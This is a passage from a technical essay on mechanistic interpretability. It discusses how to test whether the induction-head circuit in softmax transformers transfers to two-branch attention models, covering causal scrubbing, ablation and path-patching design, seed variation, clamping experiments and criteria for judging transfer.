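One answer is that explanations don't have to be unique. Méloux and colleagues themselves discuss the view that an explanation may be good enough if it predicts what the model does and how it responds to interventions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that no level of description is the only one that counts as the mechanism. That argument fits the present question well because the causal path could transfer even if the rule for combining matches doesn't. It helps less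 with the XOR results, where the competing explanations were at the same level and served the same purpose.

Alternatively, many of the competing circuits may be versions of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that structurally different circuits in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters were functionally interchangeable. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) functionally tested its own set of circuits and found that they were not interchangeable, so each case has to be checked separately.

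The most useful reply for induction is to run more interventions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units P and Q, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit with only P reproduces every output, and so does a circuit with only Q. The two circuits are the same size, so preferring the smallest doesn't decide between them. But if we force Q to 1 when the input is 0, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only P predicts 0. Forcing P to 1 rules out the circuit with only Q in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both units. The same approach would help where two groups of heads can each copy a word without the other, as token and concept induction heads can in Llama-2-7b.

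Even with more interventions, researchers still have to choose which kind to use, and that choice can change the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to completely different conclusions about the same neurons. It also extended the question from toy networks to pretrained language models from three families. Alternative groups of neurons were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. If the same holds for attention heads, repetitions that the models predict confidently would be the best place to compare induction circuits.

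Circuits can also vary within a single architecture. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 recurrent networks that all perfectly tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of 1s. For each network, it measured the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer. A group met this test if swapping in its activations from another input changed the output to match that input more than 90% of the time. The smallest group had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. A difference between one softmax model and one two-branch model might therefore be no larger than the difference between two training runs of either.

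### How much does the textbook account explain?

The standard description of induction is incomplete even for a small softmax model. One team tested this description with causal scrubbing, a method that replaces all activations that should be irrelevant under a hypothesis with activations from another, randomly chosen input. If the hypothesis is right, the model's loss should stay the same.

The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no feed-forward layers. The team studied two induction heads and measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help. Replacing both heads' entire output with their output on another text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. The percentages below show how much of this 0.053 increase each hypothesis recovered. For the first three columns, the team restricted only the queries, only the keys or only the values.

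| What the induction heads may use | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the other first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also the real attention patterns of the previous-token head and three others | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |

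In the textbook account, queries and values come straight from the token embeddings, and keys come only from the previous-token head, which reads only the preceding token. Testing this account with causal scrubbing recovered 35%. The idealised attention patterns described earlier had recovered about 65% of an induction head's contribution in a similar model, but that test replaced only the head's attention pattern, whereas causal scrubbing also restricts the information the head receives. Some of the researchers behind the original induction work had guessed roughly these numbers when the team described the experiment to them.

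The joint figure of 35% is close to the product of the three separate ones, $0.51\times0.79\times0.90\approx0.36$, so the errors seem to compound. Queries were the weakest part. The induction heads' queries used the current token and also what first-layer heads had written about it and the two tokens before it.

The last row of the table recovers 91%, but it explains less because it leaves four first-layer heads unchanged without describing what they do. To make the hypothesis more specific, the team treated three of those heads, which mostly attend to copies of the current token, as if they attended only to the current position. That recovered 86%. Adding a crude rule for the places where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after quotation marks and after "a" or "an", raised the figure to 89%.

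These percentages can fall below zero or exceed 100%, so they aren't literal shares of the mechanism. They still make transfer harder to judge. If the textbook account also recovered 35% in a two-branch model, the simple circuit would have transferred, in that it would describe both models about equally well, but whatever it leaves out could work quite differently in each. A two-branch model might even follow the textbook account more closely than the softmax model does.

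Causal scrubbing doesn't depend on softmax or on the network being a polynomial, so researchers could run it on both architectures. A two-branch head has two sets of queries and keys, so they could test each branch separately to see whether both match tokens.

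## What would a cross-architecture replication have to show?

A convincing replication would have to show that gated attention models copy tokens through the same causal path as softmax models, in which a previous-token head supplies the keys that a later head uses to find the token to copy. It would also have to show that the two architectures differ little more than separate training runs of one architecture do. Nobody seems to have published such a study, though earlier experiments cover most of its parts.

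### Which models to train

A replication could use the four pairings of attention and feed-forward layer that Riggs trained for *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*. Training each pairing at two depths, say two and twelve layers, with five random seeds per depth would give 40 models. All of them should have the same tokenizer, width, number of heads and positional encoding, and train on the same text in the same order.

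All four pairings are needed because the two changes could interact. Suppose switching to two-branch attention lowers a copying score by 3 points in models with SwiGLU and by 20 points in models with bilinear layers. Someone who compared only a standard model with one that had both changes would find a large difference but couldn't tell what caused it.

The new models should also avoid the confounds in Riggs's comparison. The extra query and key matrices in a two-branch layer hold about 2.7 million weights at a width of 1,152. Adding 768 hidden units to a softmax model's feed-forward layer adds as many weights without changing its heads. Both kinds of attention should normalise their queries and keys, or neither should.

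A replication would need to tune learning rates separately for each kind of model, with the same number of trials for each. Arora and colleagues did this when they compared transformers with state space models. Each of their experiments involved about 200 small models, and the whole project took less than 10,000 GPU-hours.

Riggs's released models would allow a cheap rehearsal, since researchers could try out every measurement on them before training anything.

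### Equal training or equal loss?

Researchers could compare the models after the same number of training tokens or at the same loss, and the two choices can give different results.

Models trained on the same number of tokens have seen the same text, but one architecture may be further along in learning. This matters because induction heads form abruptly in softmax models. Suppose they form after 2 billion tokens in softmax models and after 2.5 billion in two-branch models. A comparison at 2.2 billion tokens would suggest that the mechanism doesn't transfer, while one at 10 billion would not show the delay.

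Matching models on loss corrects for a general difference in learning speed. In Riggs's comparison, this would mean training the two-branch models on about 4% more batches. But models with equal loss on ordinary text can still differ in how well they copy.

A replication should save checkpoints throughout training and compare the models at both equal tokens and equal loss. If two-branch models copy worse at equal tokens but equally well at equal loss, they probably learn the same thing more slowly. If they also copy worse at equal loss, copying is harder for them or less useful to them.

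Tests of the mechanism also need a minimum copying accuracy, because a model that can't copy has no copying mechanism to examine. A replication could use the 95% threshold from *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, and should report how many runs of each kind failed it. If all 20 softmax models passed but only 8 of the 20 two-branch models did, that difference would be an important result, even if those 8 used the familiar circuit.

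### How different are two runs of the same architecture?

The baseline for every comparison is the variation between seeds, which is much larger for some properties than for others. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) tracked attention to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. For each model and checkpoint, he recorded the average for the head where this attention was highest.

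Strong attention to the previous token appeared at a consistent point in training, typically after about 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens. A curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation across all the models, although the larger ones started somewhat earlier and reached higher peaks. The layer containing the strongest head varied much more between seeds than the timing did, and the results for position also depended on how Trott measured attention.

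A two-branch model that formed its previous-token head after 10 billion tokens would differ strikingly from these softmax models. A previous-token head in layer 4 instead of layer 3 would mean little. Trott measured only where heads attend, so his results don't establish that the heads he tracked function as previous-token heads.

Mechanisms can vary within an architecture too. In the associative recall experiments by Arora and colleagues, the first layer retrieved the answer in nearly every successful Mamba model, but the second layer did so in the model of width 32.

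*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) examines whether two teams that train models with the same architecture and data get the same attention heads. It compares heads by their matrices of attention scores, which are between tokens and so don't depend on how each model arranges its residual stream. A comparison across architectures should instead use each position's contribution to the output, because equivalent two-branch heads can have scores of opposite sign.

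An invented example shows how much five seeds can establish. Suppose that removing the induction heads destroys the following share of each model's copying ability:

| Attention | Five seeds | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 72%, 78%, 80%, 84%, 86% | 80% |
| Two-branch | 70%, 74%, 77%, 81%, 83% | 77% |

The difference of 3 points is well within the spread between seeds. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −5 to 11 points, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a 10-point difference. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence of transfer. The researchers should decide beforehand how large a difference they would tolerate, and claim transfer only if the whole interval falls inside that margin. The sample size is five models per group, regardless of how many heads and text sequences the researchers measure in each model.

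### From copying to candidate heads

The first measurement is the loss on a sequence of random tokens followed by an exact repeat. The copying gain is the loss on the first half minus the loss on the second. Researchers should also test longer sequences, sequences in which only one token recurs, and sequences with several matches, because the two kinds of attention could differ on these even if they handle a single exact repeat equally well.

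Researchers should next find the heads that might be responsible. The ordinary prefix-matching score fails for two-branch heads, so they should score heads in both architectures by how much each head's contribution from the induction target, or from the positions just after it, raises the correct token's logit.

Including the OV circuit is useful even in softmax models. Chen and colleagues used a score for the whole head to find the training samples that promote induction. A score that used only the QK circuit worked less well.

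Researchers should choose the candidate heads on one set of random sequences and ablate them on another, so that a head that scored highly by chance doesn't bias the result. Ablating the top one, two, four and eight heads in turn would show whether copying depends on a few heads or is spread over many.

### The same intervention can do different things

Removing part of an attention head can have different consequences in the two architectures, even if the code is almost identical. Suppose a softmax head gives 0.90 of its weight to the match, 0.06 to the start marker and 0.04 to everything else. If we hide the match before softmax, the start marker's weight rises to 0.60 and the other tokens' to 0.40, so the head loses the right token and also writes ten times as much of the wrong ones. In a two-branch head that gives the match a weight of 1 and every other position 0.01, hiding the match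 leaves the other weights at 0.01.

| Intervention | Softmax head | Two-branch head | Version that allows a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a position before computing weights | other weights grow | other weights stay the same | subtract that position's contribution afterwards |
| Set the query to zero | attends equally to every position | writes nothing | use the query from an unrelated text |
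| Add a constant to every score | no effect | changes the weights and their ratios | avoid |
| Set one branch to zero | no counterpart | writes nothing | replace the branch with its average |
| Set the head's output to zero | writes nothing | writes nothing | the same in both |

Zeroing a branch sets the head's output to zero because the branches are multiplied together. This happens even if the branch was constant and did nothing useful, so the result isn't evidence that the branch matters. Replacing the branch with its average keeps the head active and removes only the branch's variation across positions.

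In the hand-built two-branch head, both branches score 1 for a match and 0.1 otherwise. In a context with one match and nine other positions, replacing one branch's scores with their average, 0.19, gives the match a weight of 0.19 and each other position 0.019. The match then outweighs each of them by 10 to 1 instead of 100 to 1. The head's output is also much smaller, which could damage copying even if its selection were still good enough. Dividing the output by 0.19 restores the match's weight to 1 and raises the others to 0.1, so any remaining damage comes from poorer selection.

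Replacing a branch's scores with their overall average can also mislead researchers. If the branch scores +1 for matches on half the vocabulary and −1 for matches on the other half, the average is close to zero, so the replacement silences the head again. Researchers can avoid this by calculating a separate average for each current token. Likewise, a separate average for each distance preserves the branch's preference for nearby positions while removing its response to particular tokens.

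### How much copying depends on the heads?

Ablating whole heads avoids most of these problems. The following numbers are invented. A model has a loss of 10.8 on the first half of a random sequence, which is what uniform guessing gives with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, and a loss of 0.8 on the repeat. Its copying gain is 10.0. Ablating the candidate heads raises the loss on the repeat to 8.8, while ablating the same number of random heads raises it to 1.3. The share of the gain that each ablation destroys is

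$$\frac{8.8-0.8}{10.8-0.8}=80\%, \qquad \frac{1.3-0.8}{10.8-0.8}=5\%$$

The model therefore depends on the candidate heads for most of its copying. The remaining 20% could come from other heads. Without the candidate heads, the model still typically gives the correct token about seven times the probability it would have under uniform guessing.

Because loss is logarithmic, the 5% for random heads is a larger effect than it sounds, with the typical probability of the correct token falling from 45% to 27%. Researchers should therefore report the losses as well as the percentages.

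Researchers should also remeasure the loss on the first half after each ablation. If it rises from 10.8 to 11.8, the damaged model is making confident wrong guesses about unpredictable tokens. Its remaining copying gain is then 11.8 − 8.8 = 3.0, so the ablation has destroyed 70% of the gain instead of 80%.

One set of random heads isn't always an adequate control. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that a large effect from ablating random heads in Pythia 1B depended mostly on which heads the draw included. It recommends at least five draws when the effect is large or goes in an unexpected direction. Each draw should have the same number of heads in each layer as the candidate set. In a two-branch model, the random heads should ideally also write vectors of similar length to those the candidate heads write, because the attention formula doesn't limit that length.

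### Why attention patterns are not enough

A head can have a strong induction pattern without the model relying on it. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* by trying to encourage induction through the training data. They trained models with softmax attention and SwiGLU on The Pile, at 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, with three seeds per condition. Some models saw only natural text, while others also saw short snippets of 20 random tokens followed by a second copy in the same or reverse order. The snippets were most frequent at the start of training and gradually disappeared. Models of the same size had the same compute budget.

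Sabry and Belz then scored each head by its attention to induction targets on 50,000 new sequences and ablated the highest-scoring head in each layer. They describe these heads as the top 2% in each layer, although the layers had only 12 to 24 heads. They set the selected heads' outputs to zero and left the queries, keys and softmax unchanged, which prevents the remaining attention weights from growing.

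After ablation, the models were tested on 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word, with ten examples in the prompt. The table shows the percentage change in average score for models trained on natural text alone and for models also trained on the same-order snippets.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads ablated | Natural text: random heads ablated | With snippets: induction heads ablated | With snippets: random heads ablated |
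|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At the two smaller model sizes, the snippets made induction patterns appear in earlier layers. But the models trained only on natural text lost more performance when their top induction heads were removed. Sabry and Belz conclude that the snippets tended to produce redundant induction heads, and that training can make a mechanism visible without making the model depend on it.

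The general point is well supported, but the ranking is less certain. If we subtract the effect of removing random heads at 0.5 billion parameters, the natural-text models lose 10.4 points and the snippet models lose 14.1, which reverses the order. At 0.13 billion parameters, removing random heads improved the natural-text score by 17%, so those measurements must have been noisy. The snippets also replaced some natural text, which could have affected the tasks in other ways.

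Attention strength was also a poor guide to dependence across model sizes. The highest induction scores were close to 1 at 0.5 billion parameters and well below 0.5 at 1 billion, but the ablation hurt the larger natural-text model more than the smaller one. Averaging each layer's scores over three seeds may explain part of the drop, since this lowers the peak if the strongest head is in a different layer in each seed.

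Comparing attention patterns wouldn't establish whether an induction mechanism transfers between architectures, because the mechanism could be absent when the patterns are similar or present when they are weaker. A replication should also measure directly how ablation affects copying, since simple prompt tasks involve much more than copying.

### Cutting one path

An ablation shows that a head matters but not where it gets its information. To test the induction circuit, researchers need to cut the connection from the previous-token head to the induction head's keys and leave both heads otherwise intact.

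Researchers can use path patching to compute the induction head's keys from the previous-token head's output on an unrelated sequence, while every other component still receives that head's real output. The unrelated sequence should not contain the current token, which could create a false match. Using another sequence is better than setting the path to zero because, with no information in its keys, a softmax head might attend evenly to all positions while a two-branch head might write nothing.

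A two-branch head has two sets of keys, so there are two connections to cut. In the hand-built example, cutting either one lowers the match's weight from 1 to 0.1, and cutting both lowers it to 0.01. The effects aren't additive, so researchers should report the results of each cut alone and of both together.

In the invented ablation example, suppose that cutting both connections raises the loss on the repeat from 0.8 to 7.8. That eliminates 70% of the copying gain, compared with 80% for removing the candidate heads altogether, so most of the heads' contribution would depend on that path.

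Softmax models set the standard for this test because they don't follow the simple account perfectly either. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, ran the reverse experiment on a two-layer softmax model without feed-forward layers. They kept only the paths that a hypothesis called important and replaced the rest. They measured how much of the induction heads' effect this explained with

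$$1-\frac{\text{average }|L_H-L|}{\text{average }|L_0-L|}$$

where $L$ is the original loss on a token, $L_H$ is the loss with only the important paths intact, and $L_0$ is the loss with both induction heads reading an unrelated text. Letting only the previous-token head inform the keys explained 53.3%. Restricting the queries and values to the current token's embedding and the target's embedding as well explained only 28.2%.

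The figure rose to 73.5% when they added paths from other first-layer heads and from the last three tokens, and accounted for one head's tendency to copy tokens that often repeat, whether or not the preceding token matches.

The choice of metric affects these numbers. The formula takes the absolute difference for every token, so an improvement on one token can't cancel a worsening on another, as it could if we compared average losses. Percentages from two architectures are comparable only if both use the same metric and the same test tokens.

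A replication should also test both keeping a path and cutting it, because the two tests answer different questions. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a behaviour decided by a majority vote of identical components. Any majority is enough to reproduce the behaviour, so a hypothesis can score perfectly while leaving out components that also take part. Similarly, cutting one path may have little effect because another can replace it.

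### Fixing parts of the circuit during training

To investigate why an architecture failed to learn induction, researchers can supply part of the circuit throughout training and see whether the model learns the rest. Intervening on the model only after training can't explain the failure.

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) developed this approach, which they call clamping. They trained two-layer softmax models with eight heads per layer and no feed-forward layers. Each input contained two images, each followed by an arbitrary label, and then repeated one of the images. The model had to copy the label that had followed that image earlier.

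Several heads in the second layer learned to do this. Removing the strongest one lowered accuracy by about 1%, and removing any other barely affected it. The strongest head still reached 98% accuracy with all the others removed, and the others together reached about 98% without it. Researchers who only removed heads one at a time in a replication might therefore conclude that none of them mattered.

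By clamping different parts of the circuit, Singh and colleagues separated three things that the model has to learn:

- attending to the previous token and copying it forward
- matching the current token to that record
- copying the label to the output.

Singh and colleagues tested the copying and matching parts of induction separately, supplying the other two parts each time, but didn't isolate the previous-token part. The model learned copying smoothly and matching almost smoothly. When it had to learn all three parts together, it showed the familiar plateau followed by an abrupt improvement. More image classes slowed the learning of matching, and more labels slowed the learning of copying.

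In their first attempt at clamping, Singh and colleagues froze the first layer of a trained model and trained a new second layer on top. The new layer learned much faster when its starting weights came from the same seed as the frozen layer than when they came from a different one, because it has to find the subspaces the first layer writes to. Putting a softmax model's first layer into a two-branch model could therefore fail for reasons unrelated to the kind of attention. Singh and colleagues fixed activations instead of weights to avoid this problem.

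Three of their clamps would be useful here, with some changes:

| What the researchers supply | What the comparison would test |
|---|---|
| One first-layer head that attends exactly to the previous token | whether two-branch attention can learn the rest once it has a clean previous-token pattern |
| A second-layer head with a weight of 1 on the target and 0 elsewhere | whether both models learn to copy equally fast |
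| Correct copying from the second-layer head to the output | whether matching is harder to learn without softmax |

The second clamp would be a check on the experiment, because fixing the attention weights makes that head do the same calculation in both architectures. If one model still learned to copy much more slowly, the cause would have to be the learning rate, the initial weights or the other heads.

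The third clamp needs a different design from the original. Singh and colleagues used the head's attention *scores* as the logits for the labels, which bypasses the attention softmax. Doing the same here would remove the difference between the architectures that the replication is meant to study. Multiplying each attention *weight* by a fixed number instead would preserve that difference.

These experiments take little compute at this scale. An ordinary run took Singh and colleagues about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop, and clamped runs took less time because the models learned faster. But their task is much simpler than predicting text, so clamping results could explain a failure in a language model but couldn't replace testing one.

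### Which results would count as transfer?

Researchers should settle this before they train the models, since almost any result will resemble softmax induction in some respects. Suppose they choose a margin of 15 percentage points for the share of copying that depends on a given head or path. The possible conclusions are then:

| Conclusion | What the two-branch models would do |
|---|---|
| Transfer | copy repeated random strings, and depend on the candidate heads and on the path from the previous-token head to their keys as much as softmax models do, within the margin, at both depths |
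| Partial transfer | use both steps of the circuit, but only at one depth, or with a different component or position for one step |
| The behaviour transfers but the mechanism doesn't | copy well without depending on a record of the preceding token |
| The behaviour doesn't transfer | fail to copy after tuning and longer training, although matched softmax models succeed |
| No verdict | vary too much between seeds for the margin, or the softmax models fail the same tests |

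In the hypothetical five-seed comparison, the interval from −5 to 11 points falls within the margin, so it would support transfer on that measure. An interval from −5 to 25 points would be inconclusive because it extends beyond the margin.

"Transfer" here means that both models share a causal path. They can still differ in how they combine their matches, how many induction heads they have, which layers those heads are in, and whether they have an attention sink.

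The replication needs a separate criterion for the feed-forward layers. If replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers changes these results by less than the margin under both kinds of attention, the circuit is robust to that replacement. If the change is within the margin only under softmax attention, the claim of robustness should be limited to softmax attention.

### When a negative result means little

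A two-branch model may show no induction because it is still on a plateau and needs more training. Researchers should continue at least some failed runs well past the point where the softmax models learned to copy, and try other learning rates.

The measurements could also miss a circuit that is there. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* trained models with an extra penalty on high prefix-matching scores. The penalty lowered the scores, but the models still learned to repeat random sequences. In one example, the usual attention pattern was missing and the model read the information from positions one step away. Someone who relied on the score would have concluded that these models had no induction mechanism.

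A good way to check the measurements is to try them on models known to have or lack an induction circuit. Researchers could write the weights of a two-layer, two-branch induction circuit by hand and confirm that their tests find it. They could then reverse the signs of one branch and the OV circuit. This doesn't change what the model computes, so the test results should stay the same. A one-layer, two-branch model without feed-forward layers can't perform general induction, so a test that finds an induction circuit in one has produced a false positive.

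If the tests pass these checks and a two-branch model still doesn't copy, the first clamp can narrow down the cause. If the model learns induction once it has a perfect previous-token head, the previous-token step was probably the problem. If it still fails, but learns to copy when the researchers fix its attention on the right token, the problem is learning to match without softmax.
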